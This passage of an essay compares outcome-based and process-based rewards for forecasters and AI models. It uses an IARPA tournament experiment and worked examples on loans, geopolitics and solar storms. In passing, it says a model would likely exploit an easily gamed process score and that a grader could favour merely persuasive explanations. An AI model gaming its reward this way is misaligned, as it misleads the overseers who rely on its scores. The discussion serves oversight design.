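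Luck played little part in most of this work. A much longer experiment used a geopolitical forecasting tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, from August 2014 to June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 participants to be held accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both equally. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their forecasts until each question closed.

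All three groups received the same training in good forecasting practice. Half of the process score came from counts of behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: forecasts per question, links in the written justifications, clicks on news stories and longer comments. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the justifications without seeing the probabilities. On average, about 11 people rated each justification.

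| What counted | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | How often a comment led a rater to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group held accountable for accuracy forecast best, and its lead over the process group was larger on questions that came later in the season. One would expect this if forecasters were learning things from results that the guidelines had missed. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters. It was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

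Process accountability made comments more persuasive, but raters gained no more from each change they made in response. Across all groups, 85% of the changes that raters made after reading a comment improved their forecasts, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the comment came from. An AI grader that rewards convincing explanations could similarly favor those that are more persuasive but no more useful.

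A separate group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, but this comparison is weak because the researchers recruited that group differently and didn't train it. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

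Evidence from lending is thin. Sluga asked 42 professional loan officers to choose the better of two fictional companies in each of 30 pairs, while a camera tracked their eyes. Some had to decide as if they would defend their choices before a credit committee, and expected the researcher to ask for their reasons. This group may have looked at slightly more of the information than the others, but the sample was too small for a clear conclusion. The companies were fictional, so no outcome could show which choices were right.

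### How far the experiments carry over to AI training

Some explanations for these findings depend on human feelings. Psychologists have suggested that being held accountable for outcomes makes people anxious and rigid, and that being held accountable for process reassures them. A training update changes a model's parameters by a formula, so there is no reason to expect an outcome reward to have the same effect.

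A process score can reward only what its designers already know about good judgment, which may be why the tournament's process group fell behind. The disadvantage could be larger for an AI. Forecasters in the process group still learned how each question turned out and could draw their own lessons, but a model trained only on ex ante grades receives no update from the outcome. A model would probably also exploit the tournament's process score faster than people did, because links and clicks are easy to produce.

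The tournament doesn't show that outcome rewards work under a common shock, because forecasters answered many different questions and got a steady flow of results, about three a month each. All the groups also forecast over the same ten months, so they faced the same shocks. That makes the comparison between groups fairer, but one season isn't enough to tell whether the accuracy group learned to forecast well in general or learned what the world was like in 2014 and 2015.

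The hybrid result is the most useful for developers. Weighting outcomes and ex ante grades equally reduced accuracy little or not at all and produced more persuasive explanations. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, whose model kept its reasoning grounded in the evidence when the reward included both, at least in the market it was trained on. Neither experiment establishes the right weights for a year in which a recession determines most outcomes.

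### Loan approval

Suppose a bank wants to choose between two AI loan officers. It can randomly assign applicants to them in the same months and region, so that both face the same economy and similar borrowers. If each approves several hundred loans, a year of results should be enough to detect a difference as large as that between a 2% and a 4% probability of default.

Random assignment leaves two problems. First, the bank sees no results for applicants whom both officers refuse. It could approve a small random sample of them anyway, but each loan to someone like the earlier applicant with no regular income would lose $1,360 on average. Second, if both officers report half the true PD, comparing them won't reveal the error. To detect it, the bank needs ex ante grades based on many years of default records, together with a stress test of the loans each officer chose.

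The bank can start checking its grader after one year. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 approved loans as good and 1,000 as poor, and their true PDs are 2% and 4%. In a year with average economic conditions, about 13 of the good loans and 29 of the poor ones default, and the poor group has more defaults 99% of the time. If the two groups default equally often, the bank should stop training on those marks, regardless of the economy that year. Checking whether the grader's PDs are right on average takes far longer.

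### Geopolitical forecasting

Forecasters can usually answer the same questions on the same day, and many questions resolve within months, so their rewards should depend mainly on outcomes. But the same result affects forecasters' scores differently when they report different probabilities, and the overseer still needs many separate events to judge them.

Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster reports 70% while another reports 80%. It takes about 60 independent events for Brier scores to rank the two forecasters as reliably as a grader who is right 80% of the time. With 137 independent events, the number of questions in the tournament, the scores rank them correctly about 89% of the time. But if the 137 questions fell into 14 groups, each settled by a single event such as an election, the scores would rank them correctly 64% of the time. An overseer should therefore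 count the independent events before deciding how much weight to give the scores.

For questions that won't resolve for years, the overseer has to start with grades. It can test the grader on questions that resolve sooner, by checking whether forecasts with better-graded reasoning were more accurate than other forecasts on the same question. That check would have caught the problem in the tournament, where persuasive comments were no more helpful than the rest. The grader may still be worse at judging long-range forecasts than the short-range ones used to test it.

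### Advice on a rare catastrophe

Suppose a severe solar storm would cost a country's power company $200 million, and protecting its transformers would prevent the loss for $1 million a year. The protection is worth buying if the chance of such a storm is above 0.5% a year. One model estimates the chance at 1% and recommends the protection, while another estimates it at 0.1% and advises against it.

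If the true chance is 1%, the model that reports 0.1% has the better Brier score until the first storm. It has a 90% chance of still being ahead after ten years and a 50% chance after 69 years. Asking about more power companies doesn't help, since one storm would hit them all. Comparing the models over the same years doesn't help either, because they assign different probabilities to the shock itself.

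The overseer should still learn from outcomes, by updating its confidence in each model according to the probability that model assigned to what happened. If it began with equal confidence in the two models, ten quiet years should lower its confidence in the 1% model only from 50% to 48%. A storm in the first year should raise that confidence to 91%. Ranking the models by score would treat the ten quiet years as strong evidence for the wrong model.

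Until a storm comes, the decision has to rest on an ex ante grade. The grader only needs to judge whether the probability is above 0.5%. The overseer can test the grader on forecasts of milder storms, which happen often enough to provide results, though skill with mild storms may not extend to severe ones. A stress test of the power grid can check whether the loss would be $200 million and whether the protection would work. If the company could find protection for $100,000 a year, it would be worth buying even at a probability of 0.1%, so the overseer wouldn't have to decide which model was right.
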